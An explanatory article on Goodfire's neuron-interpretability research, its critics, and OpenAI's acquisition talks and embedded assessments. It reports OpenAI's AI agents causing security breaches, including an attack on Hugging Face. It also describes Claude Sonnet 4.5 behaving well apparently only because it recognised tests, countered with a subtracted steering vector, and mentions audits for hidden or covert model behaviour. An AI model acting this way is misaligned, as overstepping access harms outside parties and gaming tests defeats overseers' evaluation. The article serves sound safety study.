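Pearce took part in summer 2024, when the programme had about 90 participants. Sharkey, then at Apollo, mentored him. According to the MATS page *Michael Pearce*, he worked on language models that are easier to decompose and on "meta-SAEs", which split SAE features into smaller ones.

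Pearce, whose PhD was about how populations evolve, returned to biology at Goodfire. In August 2025 he led *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, a study of the Arc Institute's DNA model, and in April 2026 he led a project to predict and explain the effects of 4.2 million genetic variants. Neither MATS nor Goodfire says whether Sharkey helped to recruit him.

Sharkey looks for MATS fellows with scientific judgement, mathematics, engineering skill, knowledge of AI safety and the persistence to finish a project, according to MATS. Goodfire assigned projects to people in its short fellowship, but Sharkey agrees on a project with each MATS fellow because he thinks people do better research when they care about the question.

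## Nick Cammarata, OpenAI's interest and the case for an independent company

Nick Cammarata worked on interpretability at OpenAI before he joined Goodfire. He and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that became the field's standard early test case. He later started a project to explain the neurons of language models automatically. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable in 2023 by the project's most generous measure.

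Cammarata first appears in Goodfire's history as an outside supporter, in the August 2024 announcement of the company's first funding. Deng quoted him there as a researcher "formerly at OpenAI" who thought Goodfire was the best team to turn frontier research into practical tools. She did not identify him as an employee or an investor, although she left several individual investors unnamed. It is unclear when he joined. Lee Sharkey also helped the company before he worked there, by introducing two of its founders. Both men fit McGrath's claim that good researchers bring in others they know.

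### The car and the cat

The essay argues against the superposition hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, concepts share neurons almost arbitrarily, and researchers have to untangle the network, usually with an SAE, before they can study it. Cammarata thinks he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition.

The most famous evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it responds to a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. If so, the neuron detects a single feature that researchers had misdescribed.

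He also retracts one of his own examples. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

That left the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata blames the network's design and the weak tools of the time. He trained a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories but did not mix unrelated things. For example, a small version had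 one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. This is better evidence than the reinterpreted examples because he changed one thing at a time, though someone still has to judge what counts as interpretable.

His estimate for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows new branches during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

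The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, may also be weakly active on text about other voyages or steam engines. Cammarata accepts that the figure changes with the definition and calls it a rough pointer. But almost any neuron would pass under a loose enough definition, so the claim needs a test other than whether a list of examples looks coherent.

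### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran several such tests in November. McGrath and Cammarata were among the authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, for each token. A neuron in this kind of model takes the incoming activations x and computes

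a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

It then adds a times w to the activations that later layers use. Training fixes the vectors g, u and w. SiLU stays close to zero when its input is well below zero, so the first factor works like a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign. Since w never changes, a neuron can push the model only in one direction or its exact opposite.

For each token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the earlier parts of the network that caused them and the later parts that used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that far outweighed the rest.

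Next, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. A separate model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. Text written from the descriptions could also make neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

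The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because the comparison was with random text, which even a loose description could rule out. The 73% figure is more informative, but it covers only the stronger activations. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship, soon checked parts of the claim. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Looking only at what makes it fire would suggest that it has two unrelated jobs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

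inneratom-ai (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, got a less encouraging result in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which pointed out that all of Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model and repeated the measurement on 23. With the same 2.9% limit on extra error, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%, while Goodfire's model had needed under 8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. Although the share falls as models grow, the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so there is more to explain behind a single prediction in a larger model.

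### Three critics

Most of the public argument took place in October, before these measurements came out. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings, and said the essay gave the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

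Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The November study partly answers Potts's first complaint, because it reports prediction scores rather than relying on a hunch. It does much less to answer Hilton's. Someone could know what every neuron in a model responds to and still not know how millions of them together produce a plan or a lie. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right because they measure different things.

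Potts's other complaint, that none of this makes the hard problems easier, is partly about usefulness. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. They need no extra training or labels, so they may be most useful where nobody yet has examples of the problem. These results are useful but not dramatic, which fits Nanda's verdict fairly well.

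### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

OpenAI's leaders seem to have been more impressed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents caused security breaches inside and outside the company, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. While OpenAI's staff tried to understand what had happened, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The reported acquisition price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

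*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), relays the report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. "More valuable" could refer to the public good or to the share price, and Mowshowitz doesn't say which.

The two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let in researchers from Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and Transluce, another research organisation. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. They will mainly monitor and debug training runs and work on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some.

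The other three have jobs that look more like inspections. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and will set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with findings for the company and the public. Mowshowitz wrote that Goodfire's part "seems a lot like" contract work, although he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

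Critics also complained about the programme as a whole. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from a safety job, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He was writing about the whole programme, but "hired to do a specific job" fits Goodfire's role best. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

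### Company, lab or non-profit

The first argument for a company is funding. Apollo did not have enough money to expand its interpretability team, while Goodfire has raised enough from investors to pay for computing power and salaries competitive with those at other AI companies.

A company also has to find out whether its explanations are useful. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, argued that people need to understand, edit and debug AI models to build them safely. Customers who pay for help with this will notice when it doesn't work. With enough money, a company can also back several ideas at once. McGrath and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that AI is advancing so quickly that researchers have to explore every possible route to understanding and controlling it. Goodfire has backed an unusually wide range of approaches. Cammarata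 wants to study a network's own neurons without first breaking it into other parts, Sharkey's group trains new pieces to replace the original matrices, and McGrath has argued for studying the shapes that activations form. If one of these approaches is right, some of the work on the others may be unnecessary.

Frontier labs have the strongest models, and their researchers can use what they learn straight away. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in tests of misbehaviour, but it had simply worked out that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on another saying that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the second set from the first to get a vector v, and then subtracted v from the activations during the real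 tests:

a′ = a − v.

The model apparently stopped treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. Nanda drew two lessons from this. The first was that the work became possible only once models were capable enough to recognise a test, which favours people with the newest models. The second was that a very simple method worked, while the field's more ambitious attempts at near-complete understanding had been no use.

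Non-profits can be independent of customers and investors. They can spend years on a question no customer would pay for, and they don't lose contracts when they publish something embarrassing. But they depend on continued donations. Apollo had hoped to become a centre for interpretability outside the labs, but its interpretability team did not last.

### Access, publication and who pays

These options differ less in access to models than they once did. Goodfire can study large open models without anyone's permission, and Cammarata says his results hold up in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Nobody outside the labs can check whether they also hold for the labs' own models, whose designs are secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised this problem and asked which texts Goodfire had used, since an explanation is most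 valuable on unfamiliar inputs, such as attempts to trick a model. Goodfire's placement at OpenAI may help it find out whether its results hold for such secret models. But working at a lab doesn't guarantee public evidence about its models. Shone and Dunlap, for example, ran their safety tests on open models while on Anthropic's fellowship.

Being a non-profit does not solve the access problem, because OpenAI still owns the models. METR depends on OpenAI's consent as much as Goodfire does. OpenAI's ownership also limits what Apollo can publish. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

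Commercial influence is harder to rule out. Labenz, introducing the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, said that Goodfire weighs its need for growth against its public mission when it decides what to publish and when. Outsiders can't see what it has held back, but its published work gives some reassurance because it includes unflattering results. The parameter decomposition team reported that a standard retraining method, given enough examples, beat their hand edit, and that a longer search for damaging cuts wrecked their model.

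Cammarata's essay is harder to judge, because a company that explains neural networks is worth more if they are easy to explain, and he published it within months of talks about a $5 billion sale. That is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it. Goodfire made checking easier by using open models, and inneratom-ai published the measurements on 23 models less than three weeks after Goodfire's study.

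Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, and OpenAI, whose models Goodfire will now assess, recently tried to buy it. OpenAI's rules for its assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods may help, but readers have more reason to be cautious about Goodfire's findings on either company than about METR's.

The best argument for Goodfire may be the work that others have given up. Nanda's team at DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs. He said it learned little in the first half of the year, because better scores on the usual measures didn't show that the method was useful. SAEs turned out to be good at suggesting unexpected explanations but worse than simple methods at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI and that it can test on today's models. Its members may still follow their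 curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task to test whether they have found anything. Nanda thinks the old goal of reverse-engineering a whole model to be sure it contains no deception is too narrow.

Anthropic has also turned towards nearer-term uses, such as the work on Claude's awareness of tests, though its fellows' neuron study shows that it still supports some basic research. At several points, a two-week check would probably have ended the work on parameter decomposition. The first method from Sharkey's team worked only on toy networks, and more than a year after publishing it, the team had still not fully reverse-engineered even a tiny language model. Goodfire has kept paying for that work. Philanthropy contributes too, but Apollo's experience suggests that donors who will support a whole team are hard to find.
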